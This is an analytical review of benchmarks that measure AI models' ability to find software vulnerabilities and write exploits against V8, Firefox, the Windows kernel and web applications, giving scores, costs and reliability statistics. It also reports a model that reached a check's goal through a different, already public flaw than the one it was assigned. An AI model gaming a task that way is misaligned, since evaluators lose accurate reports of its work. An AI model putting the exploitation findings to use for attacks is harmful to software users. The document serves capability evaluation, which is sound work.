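The two groups disagree about what to count. Lee and Brumley object to pass-or-fail scoring because it hides where a model stops and how fast it is improving. If they had counted only code execution, eight of the nine models would have scored zero in their main runs. Opus 4.7, which was stuck at the sandbox, would have looked the same as Haiku 4.5, which could barely trigger a flaw, and developers would not have known that some models were two steps away from a complete exploit and others three or four.

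Wang and colleagues chose code execution because it is a clear and severe outcome that means much the same thing in any program. They concede that this leaves out serious partial results, such as the ability to read and write memory freely. They also warn that a skilled attacker could complete a model's unfinished exploit, which is a good reason to record unfinished exploits.

The best argument for ExploitGym's approach is its breadth. A secret can be placed behind almost any program, so ExploitGym can cover hundreds of projects and an operating system. Lee and Brumley had to build their checks into V8 and would need new ones for another engine. As a result, their benchmark covers 41 flaws, all in one program, and a model unusually good at exploiting JavaScript engines would score higher than its general exploit-writing ability warrants.

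Averaging partial credit into a single score can also hide whether a model can write an exploit. Nine of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities are in its three lower tiers. A model that earned all nine on every flaw but never escaped the sandbox would score 56%. A model that took over V8 completely on 23 of the 41 flaws and achieved nothing on the rest would also score 56%, but only this second model can write an exploit. Reporting the counts for each tier avoids this problem.

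Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simpler test that shows how much this choice can matter in practice. The model receives known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs without the browser's outer sandbox and some of its other defences. It earns half credit for a particular kind of control over the processor and full credit for a working exploit. Claude Opus 5 earned at least half credit in 87% of 250 trials and Claude Mythos 5 in 90%, so they look about equal on that measure. But Opus 5 finished the exploit in only 52% of trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. A developer deciding who should have access to the model would want both figures, because Opus 5 often got close to a working exploit without finishing it.

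### Automatic checks or an AI judge

Lee and Brumley also object to AI judges, which they consider inaccurate and biased in ways that depend on the judging model. This is a serious concern for exploit writing, because a model may output a false claim that it has gained control of memory, and an AI judge might score that claim as a success. Requiring the model to retrieve a random number prevents this. Automatic checks also give the same result every time, which matters if the scores are used in training.

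The objection applies only partly to ExploitGym, because the secret serves as an automatic check that every successful attack must pass. The AI judge then decides whether the model used the intended flaw, so its mistakes can change how a success is classified but can't make a failed attack count as a success.

ExploitGym tested two AI judges on 58 successful runs that two authors had labelled by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with the hand labels on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. On 313 runs from the benchmark itself, the two judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, and people settled the disagreements.

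Claude was the only judge of the runs Anthropic carried out, however, including Mythos Preview's 157 successes. The hand-labelled set contained 28 exploits of unrelated flaws, and Claude wrongly accepted two of them, or 7%. Claude rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's runs, so if it wrongly accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate, about five of the 157 successes should not have counted. An error rate based on two mistakes is very uncertain, but it would have to be several times higher to eliminate Mythos Preview's lead of 37 over GPT-5.5.

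Anthropic's newer runs depend more on the judge's accuracy. For the Mythos 5.1 results, Anthropic had the model judge its own exploits. A stronger model may well be a better judge than Opus 4.6, but it might also be lenient with its own reasoning. The check against human labels covered only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench avoids these problems because it doesn't check which flaw a model used to reach the top tier. Its check confirms only that the model's code ran. OpenAI describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different V8 flaw that was already public, and used that one to run its code. An AI judge of the kind ExploitGym uses would probably have rejected the attempt. Each benchmark would reject some exploits that the other accepts, so an evaluator could reasonably combine them, using automatic checks for what the exploit did and an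 AI judge, backed by human reviewers, for how it did it.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved quickly since May. OpenAI listed these scores in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not listed | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not listed | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

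The ExploitBench column gives the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model showed, with full marks for any flaw on which it ran its own code. Astra's 100% means it ran its own code in all 41 tasks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Four months earlier, the best model had done so in 18. It is harder to tell from a score below 100% how many exploits a model completed. In principle, a model could score 78.5% without completing any, since showing every capability except code execution would earn 94%.

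The number of attempts also affects the percentages. OpenAI pooled the results of five attempts at each flaw, whereas Anthropic calculates its percentage from three, and extra attempts can raise a pooled score but never lower it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports an average of 11.8 capabilities per attempt and complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts (54%), half of them with encouragement from the harness. This 54% isn't comparable to Astra's 100%, because a model that exploited every flaw once in five tries would score 100% by OpenAI's method but 20% if each attempt were counted separately.

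The gap between Anthropic's models matches the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports that the model improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the two models were close with a two-hour limit, but Opus 5 fell behind when the limit was six hours.

The ExploitGym scores come from a revised version with 869 tasks, in which the model has no internet access. Astra's 42.4% is about 368 tasks. In May, all the models together, including some runs of six hours, had solved 239 of the original 898. Many flaws that had looked possibly unexploitable were therefore just too hard for the models of the time. The benchmark still has room to separate strong models, but nobody knows how much, because some of the remaining flaws may be unexploitable. The scores are also weak evidence about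 hardened targets, because ExploitGym leaves the mitigations off by default. Rerunning the solved tasks with mitigations on, as was done in May, would give only a minimum for success under those conditions.

ExploitBench, by contrast, is saturated, and OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score is partly due to contamination. In response, the company built a new version from 20 more recent high-severity V8 flaws, which became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). To succeed, a model must run code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% in similar settings with fewer limits. Using that score, Astra's lead is a little over threefold instead of sevenfold.

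The new test is also harder, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% does not measure contamination. The new test uses different flaws, requires the exploit to work in released versions of Chrome, and is scored on how often the model ran its own code, with no partial credit. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%.

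## Whether exploit writing and bug finding can be measured apart

Separate tests cost more than one broad test of hacking ability, so a developer needs a reason to run them. The case for separation has three premises:

- Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different kinds of work.
- Models' abilities at the two diverge, so a score for one is a poor guide to the other.
- Exploit writing adds risk even when the model finds no new flaw.

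Testing exploit writing separately from bug finding is justified only if the two involve different work, their scores can diverge, and exploits do extra harm. If the work differed but the scores always rose together, one test would be enough for both. A developer could track only the bug-finding score if the scores diverged but exploits did no extra harm.

### Different work with a shared base

Evaluators can divide bug finding into parallel searches. Carlini and colleagues run many copies of a model on the same program, each starting from a different file, and a copy that finds nothing does not delay the others. Exploit writing is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A model must turn a flaw into an exploit primitive before it can use that primitive against the target's mitigations.

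The flaws that are hardest to find may not be the hardest to exploit. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two compiled versions of a program, one from before a security fix and one from after, with no source code or description of the flaw. It scored separately whether an agent produced an input that triggers the flaw and whether it produced an exploit that retrieves a secret from a running copy of the old version. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects, and the researchers graded each by how complicated the analysis was.

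OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 95% of the simplest tasks and 85% of the most complicated ones, while its exploit rate rose from 15% (3 of 20) to 27.5% (11 of 40). The samples are small enough that chance could explain the rise. Still, if triggering and exploiting a flaw were the same work, the exploit rate should have fallen too.

The two tasks have much in common. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 flaws and wrote 5 exploits at its highest reasoning setting, but triggered 6 flaws and wrote no exploits with reasoning switched off. Better general reasoning would therefore probably raise both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

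### The Firefox trials

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Mozilla's Firefox browser for new flaws and sent the results to Mozilla. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

Anthropic then gave the same model the flaws and asked it to write exploits for them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both were crude because they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one, and predicted that the gap between the two abilities would not last long.

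Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a standardised test of exploit writing. The model starts from one of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it can look through the others and choose which to pursue. It gets five attempts from each starting point, or 250 in all. Opus 4.6 achieved full code execution in 2 attempts (0.8%) and Mythos Preview in 181 (72.4%). Claude Opus 5 later scored lower than Mythos 5 on the same test.

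Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, which it picked out whichever crash it started from, so the 72.4% figure is not the share of flaws it can exploit. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, full code execution fell to 4.4%, although the model got at least as far as a controlled crash in 85.2% of attempts. Overall it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

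The comparison between the models still holds, because Opus 4.6 had access to the same two flaws and almost always failed to exploit them. But the improvement was narrower than it looks from the headline figure, because Mythos Preview reliably exploited only two unusually favourable flaws and usually got only partway with the rest.

Part of the test is choosing which flaw to work on, a skill that doesn't fit neatly under bug finding or exploit writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when the two best flaws were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model had recognised both flaws as promising but could not turn them into primitives. Without those two, it explored the other flaws more deeply.

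Bug finding improved much less between the two models. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, though Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74% after a later update.

A single ability could lie behind both sets of scores, because an exploit takes many steps and small improvements at each step compound. Suppose an exploit took 16 independent steps, each as hard as one CyberGym task. Opus 4.6 would then succeed 0.74¹⁶ of the time, or 0.8%, which matches its Firefox result. Mythos Preview would succeed 0.83¹⁶ of the time, or about 5%. Sixteen is just the number that reproduces Opus 4.6's result, and real steps are neither equal nor independent. On this rough model, the length of the chain explains only a small part of the jump to 72.4%. Even if one ability did lie behind both sets of scores, nobody could have predicted that result from the CyberGym scores.

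### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic designed the Firefox trials and ran them on its own models. CyberBinGym is a useful outside check because academic researchers scored models from three companies on both abilities using the same 100 tasks.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Wrote a working exploit | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
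| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 differ by three tasks at triggering flaws, which could easily be chance, but by 14 at exploiting them. Some of the tasks may allow no exploit, so Wijayadi and colleagues also looked at the 22 tasks that at least one model had exploited. On those, GPT-5.6 got no further than a crash twice, Opus 5 did so 13 times and Kimi K3 17 times. Longer and more expensive runs may explain some of GPT-5.6's lead over Opus 5, but Kimi K3's runs cost the most and produced no exploits.

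However, the ranking is the same in both columns. Better bug finders still tend to be better exploit writers, but the first column does not predict the size of the difference.

Epoch AI tried to assess the two abilities separately for Mythos Preview in June 2026. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, on which the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance in exploit writing. The index also covers other skills, since it includes CyberGym, cyber ranges and a test of writing detection rules for defenders. But much of the gain came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which isolate exploit writing.

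Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it counted published vulnerabilities instead. The number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits for that access programme, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

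The best evidence for this doubt comes from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and reported four others that were not real. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced issues than earlier tools had. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that AI models were already very good at finding flaws. The result could equally mean that curl had few flaws left, so even a far better bug finder would have found almost nothing.

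Figures from Carlini and colleagues suggest that discovery did improve. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. At the top level, complete control over what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. A stronger model may work for longer in a single run, so the comparison does not quite hold effort fixed. Even so, bug finding seems to have at least doubled while full exploitation appeared for the first time.

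### Risk without a new flaw

An attacker who uses N-days does not have to discover the vulnerabilities. Xiao and colleagues tested how far models could get when starting from a fix, using 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model received the change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the original bug report and the test that came with the fix. Each model had three attempts to trigger each flaw, and then three to turn each proof of concept into an exploit.

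Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and exploited 8. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 but exploited only 2, so the study also adds to the evidence that the abilities diverge. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes the source code of a fix before shipping it to users, and the median wait for these flaws was 19 days. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit ready long before users could install the update.

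Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the browser and its sandbox, so these exploits are not complete attacks on Firefox. Their Windows results come closer to real harm. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and gave the models compiled code from before and after each fix, along with Microsoft's short public notices. The models attacked a live copy of Windows Server 2025, starting from a low-privilege account.

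Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the flaws, for a total of about $2,200. It took full control with 8 of them, for $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 flaws but never took control. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of machines and does not force a restart until day 11. An attacker would still need a way onto the machine.

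Xiao and colleagues also suggest that Microsoft may need to rethink its ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those. The model took full control of the machine using a flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely", which is stronger evidence than a crash alone.

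How much risk a model adds depends on what attackers already have. If a working exploit is public, they can copy it and have little need for a model to write another. A model adds the most risk for the many flaws that maintainers have fixed but nobody has bothered to write an exploit for.

Bug finding by itself helps defenders more than attackers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's engineers generally decide what to fix by looking at the type of memory error and assuming that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort, rather than by writing an exploit. A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would therefore give Mozilla most of what it needs, while an attacker using it would have to find someone to write the exploits.

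### When the model uses a different flaw

The evidence so far supports all three premises, but it does not show that evaluators can separate the two abilities cleanly. A test of exploit writing depends on the model exploiting the flaw it is given, but in ExploitGym the models often exploited a different one. Wang and colleagues counted all the runs that retrieved the secret, then counted those that did so through the given flaw.

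| Model | Retrieved the secret | Through the supplied flaw | Through another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Usually, while studying the supplied flaw, the model came across a nearby one that was easier to exploit. Less often, it treated the supplied flaw as a dead end and searched for others, sometimes by auditing the source code or running a fuzzer. It may also have learned of some flaws in training, since the benchmark uses old software versions.

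The benchmark's creators privately told Epoch AI that they estimated 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution with the mitigations off. For the other third or so, the model could get the secret only through a different flaw.

Counting only exploits of the supplied flaw makes the comparison between models fairer, and it suits a defender who wants to know how serious one flaw is. But discovery can still affect the score. A model that finds an easier flaw, gets the secret and stops will fail the task, even though it might have exploited the supplied flaw in the time left. This would lower the scores of the models that are best at finding alternatives, and GPT-5.5 used another flaw more often than any other model.

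Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% when only exploits of the supplied flaws count, and by 8% when exploits of any flaw count. The narrower count better measures exploit writing, but the broader one is a better guide to what the model could do to the same software in the real world, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Evaluators can publish both counts from the same runs, as Wang and colleagues did.

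CyberBinGym has the same problem in a milder form, because exploiting any flaw counts toward its exploit score. In 7 of the 26 successful runs, the model exploited a different flaw from the one the fix had led it to. In four of those, GPT-5.6 had judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and searched for a better one.

### Exploits as a check on findings

Exploit writing can also make a model better at bug finding, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview makes relatively few false reports. Writing an exploit can also correct a mistaken judgement about how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that looked unexploitable from the source code, because a standard mitigation should have blocked any attack. The mitigation did not in fact apply, which they discovered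 only because Mythos Preview tried to write an exploit and succeeded.

If exploit writing helps a model find bugs, then a discovery score partly measures exploit writing. The overlap is probably small for memory errors, because a crash is already good proof of a bug. Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits, yet all 112 of its bug reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla described real bugs, though not all of them mattered for security. Mozilla's own harness also relies on test cases that reproduce the bug and doesn't need a finished exploit.

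Bug finding and exploit writing are likely to overlap more for logic flaws, where proving the flaw can mean carrying out the attack. An evaluator would struggle to score the two separately for such flaws, and separate scores would be less useful.

### Measuring both on real systems

Some evaluations, including OpenAI's expert-led browser trials and Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, deliberately measure the two abilities together. A FrontierCyber challenge gives the model a target (such as a phone, database or online service), a fixed starting position, and an objective such as reading someone's messages. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data that it can reach only by achieving the objective.

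Irregular argues for this design because finding a flaw may not lead to an attack. The vulnerable code may not run in real deployments, an attacker may be unable to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything valuable. Isolated tasks also leave out surveying an unfamiliar system and deciding where to look, which is an important part of an attacker's work.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty before any model attempts them, and the results suggest that its predictions are rough.

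| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. The total score is therefore easier to interpret than the breakdown by difficulty.

The total shows whether a model can reach an attacker's goal, which neither a discovery score nor an exploit score can establish alone. It does not show why Astra improved. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol did not identify, so better discovery was probably part of the reason. Exploit writing may have improved more, because on separate benchmarks Astra led Sol by about 6 percentage points in bug finding (SEC-bench Pro) and 12 in exploit writing (ExploitGym). But Sol's score on SEC-bench Pro was already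 high, which left less room for improvement.

Irregular considers the distinction meaningful. Its researchers give separate credit for finding a real vulnerability or building a primitive, even if the model never reaches the objective. The suite also includes some old software with known flaws. Irregular labels those challenges separately because, it says, finding new flaws and exploiting known ones "answer different questions".

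### One benchmark with several modes

An evaluator could get both kinds of information by testing models on the same flaws in different modes. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this with AgentXploit-Bench, a set of 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents.

| Mode | What the system gets | What it must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery only | Source code, which it cannot run | Work out how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation | 71.8% |
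| Exploit only | A description of the flaw and a running target | Carry out the attack | 88.0% |
| End to end | Source code and a running target | Both | 59.3% |

If the two stages were independent, the end-to-end rate would be 0.718 × 0.880, or 63%. The actual rate is slightly lower, perhaps because the system's own notes on a flaw are less precise than the description it gets in the exploit-only mode. In one end-to-end run, the system failed 29 tasks, and in 20 of those it never identified the flaw.

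Discovery was the harder stage on AgentXploit-Bench, the opposite of what happened on Firefox and CyberBinGym, probably because the flaws were of a different type. Many of the flaws in AgentXploit-Bench let an attacker read a forbidden file or run a command fairly directly, without any memory mitigations to defeat. A developer therefore can't assume that exploit writing is always the harder stage, or use results on one type of flaw to predict results on another.

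Liang and colleagues published separate scores for only one system, which used an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex, with one agent for each stage. The scores show where that system failed but cannot show whether different models have different strengths. Evaluators would have to run several models in every mode to find that out.

*BountyBench* (2025) divides the work differently, into Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks. It has one of each for 40 flaws in 25 systems, drawn from companies' bug bounty programmes. The Exploit task represents the work a company does to check an outside researcher's report. Such reports include steps for reproducing the flaw, so checking them is much easier than building an exploit from a crash or a patch. "Exploit" scores from different benchmarks can therefore measure very different things.

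Separate modes are a good answer to the complaint that separate tests miss the whole attack, but they have limits. They need flaws the evaluator already knows about, which brings back the problem of contamination. The discovery mode also gives credit only for flaws on the evaluator's list. AgentXploit found eight other vulnerabilities during its audits, and none counted towards its score.

In the Firefox trials, one model found flaws in current software, and Anthropic then gave them to other models to exploit. Irregular could also test exploit writing on newer flaws by taking the zero-days that Astra found and exploited and, before they become public, showing them to Sol. If Sol could exploit them, its earlier failures were mainly failures of discovery. If it could not, Astra must be the better exploit writer too, at least on those flaws. The sample would be small and limited to flaws that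 Astra could exploit, so it would be a fair test of why Sol missed those attacks, but not of how the two models compare in general.

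## Whether an exploit works every time

A success in the tests described so far usually means that an exploit worked once, or a few times, under the evaluator's conditions. Whether it is "reliable" is a separate matter, and people use that word for three different things:

- The model's success rate is how often a model, starting afresh, produces a working exploit.
- The exploit's repeat rate is how often one finished exploit works when someone runs it again on the same target.
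- Portability is whether the finished exploit still works on another version or configuration of the software.

A model might need ten attempts to write an exploit that works every time it runs. Another might write an exploit on every attempt, but each one might fail in four out of five runs or stop working after the next routine update.

### What several attempts can show

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts to exploit a flaw. It has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of failing three times in a row, so it succeeds at least once in three attempts 66% of the time. With eight attempts, this rises to 94%. These figures don't involve running a finished exploit a second time, so the share of reruns that work could be anywhere from close to zero to 100%.

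The calculation holds for a single flaw. Extra attempts help less across a whole benchmark, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the easy flaws and fail repeatedly on the hard ones. Lee and Brumley give enough detail about ExploitBench to compare single runs with the best of three.

| Model and what it achieved | Single runs | Flaws, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, primitive outside the sandbox | 41 of 123 (33%) | 21 of 41 (51%) |
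| Mythos Preview, primitive inside the sandbox | 99 of 123 (80%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| GPT-5.5, primitive inside the sandbox | 31 of 123 (25%) | 13 of 41 (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, primitive inside the sandbox | 24 of 123 (20%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |

If all 41 flaws had been equally hard, Mythos Preview's 33% would have become 70% over three runs. It became 51%.

At the top of the ladder, where a model runs its own code, Lee and Brumley report a median of two successful runs out of three across the 18 flaws Mythos Preview exploited. This can overstate the model's success rate because a flaw counts among the 18 only if at least one run succeeded, so none can score below one in three. A model that succeeded in 30% of attempts on every flaw would average 46% on the flaws it exploited at least once in three runs. Anthropic's models also had two further runs at each flaw, which Lee and Brumley set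 aside as a check on reliability, but their May 2026 preprint does not include the results.

Mythos Preview also exploited different flaws in different runs. It exploited 18 in the main runs and 16 when the harness prompted it to keep going, and Cheng and colleagues count 21 in total. So it exploited 13 flaws under both conditions, five only without the prompts and three only with them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives 21 as the result with prompts, but that seems to be the total for both sets of runs, or six attempts at each flaw.

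*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on mobile apps, gave agents two attempts in each of 250 test configurations. They built a working exploit in 77 configurations, succeeding on both attempts in 47 and on only one in the other 30. Overall, 124 of the 500 attempts (25%) succeeded. If every configuration had been equally hard, the agents would have succeeded twice in only about 15 of them, so most of the variation came from differences between tasks rather than from luck. The benchmark's documentation describes the attempts as "independent agent runs, not replays", so the results measure how often the model builds a working exploit, not how often the same exploit works when rerun.

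Best-of-several scores are still the right choice for some questions. An attacker who can test exploits on a private copy of the target can discard the failures and use the one that works. Mythos Preview averaged $204 a run on ExploitBench, so if 30% of runs succeeded, the first success would cost about $680 on average. Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that can hold money), counts the best of eight attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts in the updated version. Eight attempts seem fair because an attacker could rehearse against a simulated contract in much the same way, but the result does not show how often the model would succeed in a single attempt.

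### ExploitBench's three rounds

ExploitBench partly checks whether an exploit works repeatedly. The grader runs each submitted input in three rounds, with a different memory layout and new secret values each time, and credits a capability only if the input passes all three. This stops a model from earning credit with an exploit that depends on where something was in memory during one run. An audit of 615 runs found 429 submissions with a hardcoded memory address, and none earned credit that way.

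However, a model keeps credit for a capability even if a later submission fails. Lee and Brumley chose this rule so that a model could develop its primitives one at a time. For code execution there may be no later submission, because the run ends as soon as the model succeeds, and the benchmark never tests the winning exploit a fourth time.

Three successes in a row are weak evidence of a high repeat rate. An exploit that works 37% of the time would pass all three rounds in about one of 20 submissions, so a pass rules out only rates below 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lee and Brumley are right that the rule gives too little credit to flaky exploits when a model submits once, since an exploit that works half the time would pass only 12.5% of the time. But a model can submit as often as its 300 turns allow, and if it submitted that same exploit ten times, it would have a 74% chance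 of passing at least once. Models usually revise their work between submissions, so flaky exploits probably pass through repeated submission less often than this calculation suggests, but Lee and Brumley do not report how many submissions failed before the one that passed.

ExploitGym is more lenient because one retrieved secret is enough, and the model can reset the target to a clean state after a failure and try again. Wang and colleagues mention that some of the exploits that got past memory shuffling relied partly on guessing. These exploits did defeat the mitigation, but an exploit of this kind may fail many times before it works, and it gets the same score as one that works immediately.

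Google sets a more explicit standard for human exploit writers. Its *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud* (2023) announced v8CTF, the programme that pays the $10,000 rewards for exploiting flaws like those in ExploitBench. According to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*, a submission must take less than five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time. An exploit that succeeded exactly 80% of the time would pass all three of ExploitBench's rounds 51% of the time.

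An evaluator could apply Google's standard to AI models cheaply, because rerunning a finished exploit costs almost nothing compared with having a model write one. Fourteen successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that an exploit works more than 80% of the time. ExploitBench's grader already runs every submission 12 times, including runs on the patched version and in a second configuration, and usually finishes within a few seconds.

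### A near-deterministic exploit

The most striking evidence about repeat rates concerns a single V8 flaw from 2023. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a near-deterministic exploit for it, meaning one that works almost every time. They describe the publicly known exploits for the flaw as "probabilistic and uncontrolled".

Experts found the case notable mainly for the approach the model took. Seunghyun Lee, who wrote ExploitBench with Brumley, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the approach that the model could have copied. Brumley, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, cites the case as one reason to compare the model to a well-trained exploitation specialist, though not to the very best human experts.

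The public exploits may have been more reliable than "uncontrolled" suggests. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024), a conference talk by the people who wrote one of them, reports "nearly a 100% success rate". Their exploit was the second valid submission to v8CTF, so it also had to meet the 80% standard. Both descriptions can be true, because an exploit that depends on chance can still work nearly every time if the odds are good enough. Cheng and colleagues give no success rate for Mythos Preview's version, so we can't tell from their account whether it works more often than the human one. The case is good evidence that the model can carry out a plan that specialists considered impractical. It is much weaker evidence that the model's exploits are generally more dependable than people's, since it concerns only one flaw out of 41, chosen by the researchers because it was impressive.

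### When repeated tries are enough

How much an attacker needs a high repeat rate depends on what happens after a failure. The document-viewer exploit works on one attempt in five and otherwise causes a crash. If nobody notices the crashes and the attacker can keep trying, the attacker has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

A crash may end the attack, perhaps because the victim reports it. If the exploit works with probability q and each failure ends the attack with probability d, the chance of succeeding before being stopped is q / (q + (1 − q)d). When d is 50%, an attack using this exploit, which works one time in five, succeeds 33% of the time. With an exploit that works four times in five, the attack succeeds 89% of the time. When d is only 5%, the attack succeeds 83% of the time even with the exploit that works one time in five.

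An exploit that works a fifth of the time may be of little use against one official's phone, but a criminal who attacks thousands of machines at once can do a lot of damage with it. Failures also have worse consequences on some targets than on others. A failed attack on an operating system's kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas a web server may restart only the part that crashed.

When an attack needs several exploits in a row, each one has to be more reliable, because the failure rates compound. If each of three stages works 80% of the time, the whole attack works only about 51% of the time.

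A low repeat rate may also be temporary. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people at the security company Calif, all working part-time, used AI to help build a chain of browser exploits. They had a complete demonstration on Windows at the start of May 2026, but it was less reliable than they wanted. After a couple more weeks of intermittent work, it succeeded about 100% of the time. This is one team's account of its own work, but it is a reason not to dismiss a model's exploit because it often fails, since a skilled person may be able to make it reliable within weeks.

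### Other versions and configurations

Lee and Brumley say they do not grade whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the target runs, or when the target's memory is in a different state from the test machine's. They fixed all software in the test environment at a particular date so that an exploit that works today will still work when someone repeats the experiment next year. This also removes the variation needed to test portability.

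The problem is probably worst for the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues note that attackers have to tailor their approach to each build, so an exploit that works on one company's servers may fail on another's.

In one of their cases, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed the debug build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the release build. The model still worked out how to exploit the flaw in the release build, but it no longer succeeded once the researchers turned the mitigations on.

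ExploitGym reran its tasks with mitigations on, and the models could write new exploits suited to the new conditions. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how many of the original exploits would have survived the change. OpenAI's newer V8 test comes closer to measuring portability, because the model must run code both in V8 and in official Chrome releases. OpenAI has also described GPT-6 Astra adapting a browser exploit to the release build. In both cases the model could change its exploit to suit each target, so neither shows whether one exploit works unchanged on several versions.

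Web applications are easier to test this way. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a system that attacks running web applications. For each confirmed success, a second agent writes a standalone script that reproduces the exploit on the target, so anyone with the script can repeat the attack without the model. The researchers tested the system on 25 known flaws in web applications written in five programming languages. If a script works again, the first success was not a fluke, but measuring the repeat rate would take many reruns, and measuring portability would require running the same script against other versions.

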